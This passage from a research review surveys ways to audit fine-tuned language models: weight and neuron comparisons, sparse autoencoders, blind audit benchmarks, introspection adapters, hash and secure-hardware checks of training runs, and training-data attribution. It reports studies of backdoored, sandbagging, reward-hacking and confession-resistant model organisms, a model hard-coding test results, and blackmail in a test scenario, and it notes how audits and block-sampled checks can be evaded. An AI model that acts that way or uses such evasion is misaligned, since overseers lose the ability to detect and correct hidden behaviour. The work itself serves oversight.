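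The added documents also weakened the false beliefs, greatly in one Llama model and less in the others, so some of the traces may have faded because the beliefs were weaker. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) controlled for the strength of the behavior by adjusting training until different versions of a model showed the same quirk about equally often. They used three harmless quirks: believing false facts about cakes, preferring Italian food and mentioning submarines in military discussions. They trained 61 models this way and tested several inspection methods on them, including steering with activation differences.

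When the strength of the quirk was held steady, mixing in unrelated data had no consistent effect on the accuracy of activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activity. In eight comparisons, mixing clearly lowered accuracy twice, raised it twice and made little difference four times.

Other changes in training affected the oracle's success more. In integrated training, the researchers rebuilt the preference-training stage of OLMo2-1B, whose training data is public, and altered some examples to favour the quirk. The oracle identified the quirks in these models only 10.8% of the time. The researchers also trained 96 "student" models, each on answers written by either a quirky model of a different architecture or an ordinary model instructed to act out the quirk. When the answers came from a model that had learned the quirk through training,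 the oracle identified the student's quirk 16.3% of the time, compared with 41.1% for directly trained models. One possible reason is that students learn from ordinary answers and never see the stilted documents that leave such an obvious mark.

Models that learned the submarine habit from synthetic data were harder to interpret than models that learned it from existing data, even though both had the habit to the same degree. Shuffling the order of the data made little difference, at least for the cake quirk. These results come from models with about a billion weights, so they are weak evidence of how well the methods would work on large ones. But they make it hard to treat a 91% success rate on one set of organisms as an estimate for a real training run, in which an unwanted habit develops among millions of ordinary examples.

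### Comparing neurons one by one

Averages and crosscoders both compress a model's activity before anyone reads it. An inspector can instead compare the model's own neurons before and after training. Fine-tuning keeps the network's layout, so each neuron in the new model has a counterpart in the old one, and the inspector doesn't need a trained dictionary to match them.

Shone and Dunlap (2026) argue in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that researchers have paid too much attention to what activates a neuron and too little to what it adds to the residual stream. This is their answer to the usual objection that single neurons are too muddled to interpret. Each neuron in a feed-forward block adds one fixed vector, scaled by its activation. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, promotes the word "John" both in text about a password-cracking program and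 in text about who wrote one of the Gospels, but an automatic label based on the texts that activate it does not mention "John". In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, published through Anthropic's fellowship programme in November 2026, the same researchers compared each neuron of a fine-tuned model with the same neuron before fine-tuning. They used model organisms with backdoors, emergent misalignment and subliminal learning (the transfer of a trait through unrelated data such as numbers). The comparison helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours. The researchers also built auditing methods that look for the trained behaviour in the weights. They conclude that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons learned in pretraining. This fits the wrapper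 picture and would explain why labels made before a training run can still be useful after it.

They also examined public models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the forgetting methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and some seemed to work through backdoor-like mechanisms. A regulator who saw only the lower test scores could not tell whether the knowledge was hidden or removed, so inspecting a model's internals could change a decision about whether to release it.

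Neurons give a more complete account of a feed-forward block than SAE features do, because the contributions of all the block's neurons (plus a constant in some models) add up exactly to its output, while an SAE leaves a remainder. But training also changes the attention blocks, and comparing neurons reveals those changes only through their effects on later neurons. A full list of changed neurons would also be far too long to read, so the inspector still has to choose which ones to examine.

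### Looking only at the weights

All these methods except Shone and Dunlap's weight-based audits run the models on text, and text without a backdoor's trigger may never activate the backdoor. The weights are the same whatever the prompt, so Zhong and Raghunathan's *Watch the Weights* examines them instead. According to Paul (2026), in *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, *Watch the Weights* showed that the strongest singular directions of ΔW correspond to newly learned behaviours, and that these directions can reveal backdoors and attempts to make a model forget something.

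Paul asked whether the weights also show what kind of training a model had received. The study used 38 rank-8 adapters for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Ten came from ordinary supervised training on good answers. Fourteen came from DPO, which trains a model to favour one answer over another. Here the preferences were reversed, so the model learned to prefer either harmful or unhelpful answers. Ten were built from steering vectors, without any training, and four were left over from an earlier experiment.

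For each adapted matrix, Paul computed the singular values of ΔW, σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, and summarised their size and shape. One summary is the stable rank,

(σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁²

which is 1 if a single direction dominates and 2 if two directions are equally strong. Other features compared the main directions with those of the ordinary adapters. A simple classifier then separated ordinary adapters from altered ones without error, and adapters trained to prefer harmful answers from those trained to prefer unhelpful ones.

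The perfect scores are weaker evidence than they look because every ordinary adapter came from supervised training and none of the altered ones did, so the classifier may have detected the training method. The comparison between the two DPO groups avoids that problem, but its test set held only five adapters. The adapters in each group also used the same settings and differed mainly in how long they had trained, so the classifier may only have detected which text each group was trained on. Altaf's experiment, described in the first section, makes this more plausible, because swapping half the preference labels at random barely changed the update's directions.

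The classifier's score was moderately linked to behaviour. Adapters trained to prefer harmful answers complied with 26.6% of harmful requests on average, compared with 11.2% for the ordinary adapters. Across 24 adapters, the score had a rank correlation of 0.72 with compliance. But the classifier also flagged the adapters trained to be unhelpful, which complied only slightly more often than the ordinary ones.

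The classifier, which had been trained on DPO adapters, then failed completely on the adapters built from steering vectors. It rated every steering adapter as healthier than every DPO adapter. Yet the steering adapters that Paul tested had destroyed the model's ability to write coherent text, which would have been obvious from a single prompt. A developer who always trains in the same way might use such a classifier as an alarm, but an outside inspector cannot assume that an unfamiliar adapter resembles those in the classifier's training data.

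### Old dictionaries on new activity

Training a new SAE or crosscoder for every fine-tune is expensive, so an auditor may want to reuse an SAE trained on the base model. *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* tests this on Gemma-2-9B with adapters of ranks 4 to 32. It passes the difference between the adapted and base activity through a public SAE for the base model and measures

error = ‖difference − reconstruction‖ / ‖difference‖

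The base-trained SAE scored between 1.13 and 2.46 at every layer and rank, worse than the score of 1 that an SAE would get by always returning zero. SAEs trained on the differences scored between 0.34 and 0.65.

The test is harsher than a normal audit. The public SAE was trained to reconstruct the model's full activity, never on isolated differences, so it might do much better on the adapted model's full activity. The adapters also left the model's answers to test prompts unchanged, so the differences that the SAE failed to reconstruct had no visible effect on behaviour.

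The evidence that adapters write in unfamiliar directions is also hard to interpret. The best match between an adapter latent and any base latent had an average cosine of 0.071, which the paper treats as slightly above a chance level of zero. But each match is the best of 16,384 comparisons, and the best match among that many random directions in 3,584 dimensions would average about 0.066. Random subspaces of the size used would be about 77 degrees apart on average, close to the 74 degrees reported. The adapters may use new directions, or training on only about a million vectors may have left many of the new latents near their random starting points.

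An SAE trained on the original model can still reveal changes when fine-tuning strengthens something the model already had. *Finding "misaligned persona" features in open-weight models* describes such a case in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The researchers trained SAEs on the original models, fine-tuned the models on harmful data such as bad medical advice, and compared the average change in activations with the SAEs' directions. They found latents for villains, gaslighting and other worrying traits. However, an auditor who finds nothing with the original SAE cannot tell whether the run was harmless or the SAE lacked a latent for what changed.

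### Measuring what a comparison leaves out

Researchers rarely measure how much of the difference between two models their tools fail to explain. Kassem and colleagues report that their crosscoder scores within one or two percentage points of older ones at reconstructing activity. Those scores cover the models' whole activity, most of which is the same before and after training. If a run changed 1% of the energy in a model's activity, a crosscoder that captured 90% of the total could miss the entire change.

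*Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* gives one of the few direct measurements of how much SAEs miss. Squaring the errors it reports shows that even SAEs trained specifically on the differences left out roughly 12–42% of their energy (squared norm). Nobody knows whether the remainder affects behaviour. It may be noise, or it may include a rare behaviour that the SAE had too few examples to learn.

The size of a change is also an unreliable guide to its importance. OpenAI notes that the latents whose activity changes most need not cause the behaviour of interest. Its method steers the model only with latents whose change in activity has passed a size cut-off, so it can miss a small change with a large effect. Most causal tests in this area start from a known quirk. They can show that a latent contributes to misaligned advice, but they would not detect an unrelated change, such as one in how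 the model treats legal questions.

Minder and colleagues' replacement test could be adapted to measure how much a description of the new model leaves out. An inspector could keep only the described parts of the new model's activity, replace the rest with the base model's, and compare the resulting answers with the new model's own. Any difference would come from something the description had missed. The measurement would apply only to the prompts tested and the layers where activity was replaced.

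Any such test needs the base model. Szablewski and colleagues found that their methods usually worked better with a reference model than without one, but they note that many frontier models have no natural reference.

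## Checking a run from outside: blind audits, training records and data

An overseer who did not run the training may still be able to question the finished model, check a record of how the developer trained it, or read the training data.

### Audits of the finished model

The search for backdoor circuits in sparse adapters started from a known trigger. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tests auditors who aren't told what to look for. The team fine-tuned copies of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. Some models learned their behaviour from 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. Others learned from 40,000 invented documents describing tests in which the model had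 shown it.

Many of these models disclosed their behaviour when asked, which made them too easy to audit. The researchers trained them not to disclose it, using either supervised fine-tuning on answers that didn't reveal the behaviour or KTO, a method that also penalises answers that do. Each of the 14 behaviours exists in all four combinations, making 56 models.

The auditor was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the target model and set the target's system prompt, and in most runs it had one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to list ten guesses about the planted behaviour, and it succeeded if a language model judged that any of them matched. The table gives average success rates in per cent for some of the 13 configurations, with 16 runs per model.

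| Auditor's tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5 |
| Chat and plain-text completion | 58.0 |
| Chat and simulated user messages | 53.2 |
| Chat and prefilled answers | 51.6 |
| Chat and reports from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9 |
| Chat and steering towards honesty | 22.3 |

The three best tools make the target write something other than a normal reply: the continuation of a plain document, what a user might say next, or the rest of an answer whose opening words the auditor has chosen. For all three, a helper model wrote a varied set of prompts. Without the helper, the same tools were no better than chat alone, partly because the agent often ignored them. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain-text completion, the agent never used it.

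Simulated user messages worked especially well on the models that favoured Anthropic researchers. These models wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the auditor then compared how each one treated people from different companies. The auditor found the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another, while the chat-only auditor rarely found it.

None of these three tools needs the weights, which is good news for outside evaluators, although an ordinary chat window does not offer them. Tools that read or changed the model's internals helped less. In one model that was sceptical of AI regulation, SAE latents about governance raised the auditor's success from 1 run in 16 to 8. In a model that cheated on programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results, the SAE pointed to the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent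 asked general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating. Steering towards honesty made models admit to faults they did not have. (Shone and Dunlap's comparison of neurons also helped auditors find hidden behaviours, but it needs the model from before fine-tuning.)

How a model had learned its behaviour made a large difference. Averaged over all tools, auditors succeeded 51.3% of the time on models that learned from documents and received the weaker training against confessing. They succeeded 22.2% of the time on models that learned from conversations and received the KTO training, and on these models no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points. Sheshadri and colleagues say they do not know which kind of model best resembles a future frontier model.

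Even the lower figure probably overstates the auditor's ability, because every target has a planted behaviour and the auditor gets ten guesses, so it never has to decide that a model is clean. Rosu and Wang (2026) encountered false alarms in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, where they used RL to train Claude Haiku 4.5 as an auditor. When they rewarded it for concerning findings, it learned to manufacture them.

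Rosu and Wang got better results by having a judge compare two investigations of the same target and by devoting half of each training batch to targets with nothing planted. The resulting auditor scored 72.7 for audit quality and 99.6 for avoiding false positives. The larger Claude Opus 4.6 scored 68.0 for audit quality. The behaviours in the auditor's training were planted through system prompts, which is easier than changing the weights, but Rosu and Wang report that its skill carried over to AuditBench.

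### Training models to report what they learned

An auditor with access to the weights can try to make the model describe its own update. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, did this by training one adapter on thousands of fine-tuned models whose updates they had made themselves. If M is the base model, Δᵢ the update of the i-th fine-tune and yᵢ a correct description of it, they chose the adapter A that minimises the average of

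−log p(yᵢ | question; M + Δᵢ + A)

Only A changes during this training. The question is always the same, so the model must rely on Δᵢ to determine which description to give. If the adapter has learned a general way to turn updates into descriptions, it should also work on updates it wasn't trained on.

In Goel and colleagues' first experiment, each update was a rank-1 LoRA that made the model bring up a topic, such as American basketball, only when the user's message began with a particular three-digit code. They trained the adapter on 4,660 of these updates and tested it on 100 others by asking, "What topic were you trained on?" In a second experiment, each update came from 100 invented news stories about one event, and the model had to state the headline behind them. A language model scored the answers from 1 to 5. The table shows the average scores for Qwen3-4B, including those after the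 researchers swapped the two adapters.

| Adapter trained on | Tested on hidden topics | Tested on news headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden topics | 4.76 | 1.25 |
| News headlines | 1.22 | 4.22 |
| No adapter | 1.21 | 1.00 |

The topic adapter did well even though the test question did not contain the code. A separate model that read the target's answers to 20 ordinary questions scored only 1.38. The adapter also worked on updates of higher rank. With full fine-tuning, it did well on Gemma3-4B but less well on Qwen3-4B. It failed almost completely on updates that taught a different kind of thing.

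It also could not report the trigger codes. When the researchers trained adapters to name the trigger instead of the topic, the adapters got none of 100 right in any of five models. Goel and colleagues suggest that finding a trigger may be inherently harder, just as finding a password is harder than listing the outputs of a password check. An overseer might then learn that a model has a hidden habit but not when it appears.

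Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, tried to make the method general. They fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B Instruct into 682 models with known behaviours in eight categories, including backdoors, harmful role-play, odd habits and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). They then trained one shared adapter to make the models state their behaviours when asked questions such as whether they had any unusual characteristics. Their main adapter used six of the eight categories.

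They held back a tenth of the behaviours from this first stage and used them in a second. The adapter described the held-back models, a judge scored each description, and preference training taught the adapter to favour accurate descriptions over invented ones.

The adapter worked better with larger models and more varied training. With it, Qwen3 models described new behaviours from categories seen in training 37.7% of the time at 0.6 billion weights and 77.3% at 14 billion. Without it, the rate stayed below 10% at every size. Training on seven categories of behaviour instead of one raised the 14B model's rate from 20.5% to 64.4%. On AuditBench, whose models differ more from the training set, the rate rose only from 1.9% to 10.0% with five categories and then levelled off.

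The 70B adapter did better on AuditBench, where an agent that could use it found the planted behaviour 59% of the time. Shenoy and colleagues compare this with 53% for the next-best tool, but Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0% for plain-text completion, which doesn't require access to the model's weights. The adapter's lead over that method is about one point.

The adapter was more distinctive on three other sets of models:

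- **Encrypted requests.** Nine models had learned to answer harmful requests written in a cipher while refusing them in plain text. Another model condensed the adapter's reports on each into five guesses, and these included the lost refusals 57.8% of the time. The reports never mentioned the cipher.
- **Exploiting a reward model.** One model had learned 52 habits that a reward model, which scores answers during training, wrongly favoured. The adapter brought out 16 of them, compared with two without it. It never reported the aim behind them, which was to get a high score.
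- **Hidden sandbagging.** The UK AI Security Institute had made two models that sandbag, and ten earlier methods had failed to identify them reliably. With the adapter, 33.0% of their answers claimed some form of sandbagging, but the details were wrong and resembled the adapter's training examples.

The last result shows how much false positives matter. AuditBench models that do not sandbag also claimed to in 15.8% of their answers. Suppose one model in ten sandbags. A single report of sandbagging would then raise the probability for that model from 10% to only about 19%:

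(0.1 × 0.330) / (0.1 × 0.330 + 0.9 × 0.158) ≈ 0.19

Collecting many answers from one model would estimate its rate better, but Shenoy and colleagues had no harmless fine-tunes of the 70B model to compare that rate with. They also warn that the two sandbaggers may share some unrelated feature with the training models. When they applied the adapter to the unaltered base model, many of the behaviours the model reported were false and came from the adapter's training set.

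An overseer could therefore use the reports as leads to test, but not as findings. The adapter gave at least one correct description for 50 of the 56 AuditBench models, but an auditor who does not know the answer has to pick out the correct description from the wrong ones.

The method also depends on the base model. Someone has to fine-tune hundreds of models from the same base before the adapter can examine a new one, so a developer that keeps its weights secret would have to do this itself. Behaviours the base model already had are harder to bring out. In two tests, the rate of correct reports was 22% and 26% when a later fine-tune introduced the behaviour, and 8% and 10% when it was present from the start.

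All these targets were fixed before anyone built the adapter. *Symmetry Defeats Auditing* (Merrill and Medley, 2026) shows that someone who controls a model's weights can defeat adapter-based auditors.

### Checking that a restriction was kept

If a developer says that it trained only a small part of a model, an overseer with the base and finished weights can check that without interpreting anything. For a rank-1 LoRA update, the check has four steps:

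1. Before training, the developer publishes a hash of the base weights. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and in practice any change to the file changes the code.
2. After training, the overseer hashes the base weights they have received and compares the two codes.
3. The overseer subtracts the base weights from the finished ones, which gives ΔW = W′ − W for every matrix.
4. They confirm that each ΔW is either zero or has rank 1.

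Suppose one matrix has the update ΔW = [2 4; 1 2]. Its rank is 1 because the top row is twice the bottom row, so one read direction and one write direction produce the whole change. If the last entry were 3, the rows would no longer be proportional and the update would break the restriction. For a large matrix, the overseer computes the singular values and checks that all but the first are zero.

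For other restrictions, only the last step of the check differs. If the developer trained just the read-out layer, every other matrix should be identical to the original. After Deletion Tuning, every weight that changed should be zero. For TinyLoRA, the overseer can generate the random tables from the published seed, rebuild the update from the 13 numbers and compare it with ΔW.

Rounding complicates the rank test. If the developer adds the adapter into weights stored in a coarse format such as bfloat16, the computer rounds each sum, and the rounding errors look like a weak update of full rank. Handing over the adapter separately is better because the shapes of its two matrices limit the rank. The overseer can then merge the adapter into the base model the same way the developer did and confirm that the result's hash matches the deployed model's.

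The developer must publish a hash of the base model before training. Otherwise it could train without restriction, subtract a rank-1 piece from the finished model and present the remainder as the base. The rank test would pass, and the false base would hide everything else the run changed.

If a run passes the check, an outsider can rely on the frozen-base argument. To rely on the statistical guarantee for small updates, the outsider would also need a record of how the developer found the update.

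### Checking how the developer trained a model

Many developers will not give outsiders their weights. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes AFTUNE, which is meant for a customer who pays a cloud company to fine-tune a secret model. The customer supplies the data and settings and wants evidence that the company used them.

AFTUNE relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor. It runs code that the machine's owner cannot alter and produces a signed statement of which code it ran. Large models do not fit inside one, and it is slow. Even for a small image model, training entirely inside it took 211 seconds instead of 7. AFTUNE therefore trains on ordinary hardware and uses the protected processor only for checking:

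1. The company publishes a hash of the base model.
2. It divides the run into blocks, each covering a few neighbouring layers for a few training steps. During training it saves what crosses the edges of each block. Between layers, these are the activations and the gradients. Between groups of steps, they are the weights and the optimiser's state, the running averages that determine the size of each change.
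3. It sends the customer hashes of all these values, so it cannot change them later without being caught.
4. When training is over, the customer picks some blocks to check.
5. The protected processor loads each chosen block, confirms that the saved values match their hashes, and repeats the computation. The results must agree with the saved ones apart from small rounding differences. The customer learns only whether the block passed.

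Neighbouring blocks share an edge, so the values leaving one block must match those entering the next. If every block passes, the whole run is correct. The table lists the resources needed for 2,048 training examples.

| Model | Layers × steps per block | Extra training time | Storage | Time to check one block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 × 4 | 36% | 201 GB | 21 s |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 × 8 | 21% | 146 GB | 48 s |
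| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 × 16 | 18% | 131 GB | 76 s |
| Qwen3-14B | 2 × 4 | 28% | 304 GB | 30 s |
| Qwen3-14B | 4 × 8 | 17% | 206 GB | 78 s |
| Qwen3-14B | 4 × 16 | 11% | 179 GB | 122 s |

The extra training time is modest, but the storage is large for so few examples, and checking is slow. The paper's detection rates imply that the 8B run with 4 × 8 blocks had about 144 blocks. Checking all of them on one protected processor would take nearly two hours, while the run itself took 76 seconds. Several processors can share the work, but most customers would check only a sample.

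If the company tampers with k blocks and the customer checks a random fraction π of them, the chance of missing every altered block is about

(1 − π)ᵏ

A company that skips half the training steps has to fake so many blocks that checking 5% of them catches it 99.3% of the time. A small, deliberate change is much harder to catch. If the company alters a tenth of the weights at a single step, it may touch only one block, and the customer has to check half of the blocks for an even chance of finding it. An overseer worried about a planted backdoor can be certain only by checking every block.

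LoRA should reduce how much the company has to store. The frozen weights never change, so the company can save them once and after that save only the adapter's weights and optimiser state. The activations and gradients between blocks take up as much space as they would without LoRA, because every example still passes through the whole model.

LoRA also makes it feasible to check training with zero-knowledge proofs, which can show mathematically that a computation was correct without revealing the weights. These proofs are extremely slow. Jin and colleagues cite a system that added up to 15 minutes to the time a model with 13 billion weights took to produce a single token. Another system, VeriLoRA, applies such proofs to language model training, but only with LoRA, where few weights are trained.

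AFTUNE's guarantee holds only if the protected hardware is secure, the published base hash is correct, and the company sends its hashes before it can tell which blocks the customer will check. The method suits a dispute between a customer and a supplier better than a public inspection. A regulator checking a developer's own model would not have supplied the data, and would first need to know which data and settings the developer had committed to.

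The method as described also assumes a fixed set of inputs and answers, which RL does not have, so it would need an extension for RL runs. AFTUNE can check a model's outputs too, but Jin and colleagues found that this requires more precise arithmetic than the bfloat16 format allows. In bfloat16, a deliberate change to the model's activity can be as small as ordinary rounding differences.

Even if every block passes, the customer knows only how the company made the update, not what the model learned from it. Betley and colleagues trained models on insecure code, and the models became broadly misaligned. Those training runs would have passed every check, because they did exactly what the researchers had specified.

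### Tracing behaviour to the training data

An overseer who knows which data went into a run still has to work out what the data taught the model. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* describes an attempt to predict this before training starts. The company studied Dolci, a public collection of about 260,000 pairs of better and worse answers used to train the Olmo models. It ran the pairs through a model whose internal concepts it had already labelled, and used the concepts that became active to predict what preference training would strengthen or weaken. The predictions accounted for about 90% of the variation in what the models then learned.

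The analysis found that the data weakened safety training. In some pairs, the answer marked as better went along with a harmful request because the request was part of a story, while the answer marked as worse refused. When Goodfire changed the data or the training to counter these pairs, the model kept most of its gains in general ability without the loss of safety. *Probe-based data attribution*, an earlier Goodfire experiment, examined a similar problem in OLMo 2 7B. Removing the flagged pairs reduced the harmful behaviour by 63%, and swapping the two labels in those pairs reduced it by 78%.

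The method also found things nobody would have thought to test for. One group of pairs rewarded the model for writing stories about people who pass gas in a pond and kill the fish. To check that the method could find a known fault, the researchers added mentions of goblins to some of the preferred answers. The trained model then mentioned goblins in about half of its replies. The researchers traced the habit to the altered data and removed it. OpenAI's models had also developed a habit of mentioning goblins.

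After training, the model produced many more links to sources that did not exist, and it praised users who asked nonsensical questions about physics. The company reduced the number of false links but did not eliminate them, and it could not fully remove the praise. So far the method covers only preference training. Extensions to supervised fine-tuning and RL are planned.

Ai2, the institute that makes the Olmo models, explained in September 2026 why the work needed such an open system. The researchers used the individual preferred and rejected answers, intermediate versions of the model, the training recipes and a standard set of tests, which let them change one part of the process and compare the result with the official model. Few outside overseers have that much access to a commercial model.

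### Why removing suspicious examples often fails

Deleting the training examples that show a behaviour may not remove it from the model. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, an informal report from June 2026, studied habits that Gemini 3 Flash picks up in supervised fine-tuning, such as refusing to believe that the year was 2026 and resorting to blackmail in a contrived test scenario. Supervised fine-tuning was a natural place to look because Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* had found that most safety-relevant traits in Gemini came from pretraining and supervised fine-tuning rather than RL.

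The researchers fine-tuned the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from Olmo's training data. The model showed both habits when the answers came from Gemini 3.1 Pro. Both largely disappeared when the researchers used the same prompts with the answers Olmo was originally trained on, which other companies' models had written, so the difference came from the answers.

They then narrowed the search to 734 prompts whose answers mentioned a date. Training on Olmo's answers to those prompts and Gemini's answers to all the others removed the confusion about the year. But deleting those prompts and training on Gemini's answers to the rest left the confusion almost unchanged. They found the same pattern for blackmail with 540 prompts that involved role-play.

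Google DeepMind suggests that the remaining answers may contain milder versions of the habit that a filter misses, or that they may fit a character who has the habit. Good answers to the same prompts teach the model another way to respond. With deletion alone, the rest of the data determines how it responds to them.

Rosser and Lee found the same in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*. They fine-tuned a version of OLMo 3 7B on about 25,000 examples and scored each example's influence on seven behaviours using several methods, including a language model that read every example. They then removed the 10% with the highest scores, trained again, and compared the result with removing a random 10%. Only refusal of harmful requests reliably fell more than it did with random removal.

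One of the seven behaviours was telling users that their feelings are valid. Fewer than 0.2% of the examples contained words to that effect, but removing 10% of the data did not make the model say it any less. In another test, the researchers removed bold formatting from the training answers, but the model used bold type as often as before. Training on programming problems alone also produced most of the seven behaviours.

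Filtering with the scoring methods worked when a separate set of examples had taught the behaviour. When Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless ones, the trained model gave misaligned answers 18.7% of the time. Removing the 6,000 examples that the language model scored highest cut the rate to zero, compared with 13.9% after random removal.

Their explanation for the other cases resembles the wrapper picture from the first section. The model had already seen conversations with assistants before fine-tuning, and almost any assistant-like data may bring out the assistant character and its habits. This would also reconcile their results with Goodfire's, since refusal was the behaviour they could remove by filtering and the one Goodfire repaired most fully. But the evidence is incomplete. Rosser and Lee trained an adapter on 1% of the usual data, and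 filtering did not remove the habit of validating feelings, even though fine-tuning seemed to have taught it.

A developer's assurance that it removed the suspicious examples is therefore weak evidence that the trait is gone. An overseer could ask for two more training runs, one without the flagged examples and one without an equal number chosen at random, and compare the resulting models. The comparison would show whether the filter had worked, but only for behaviours someone already suspected.
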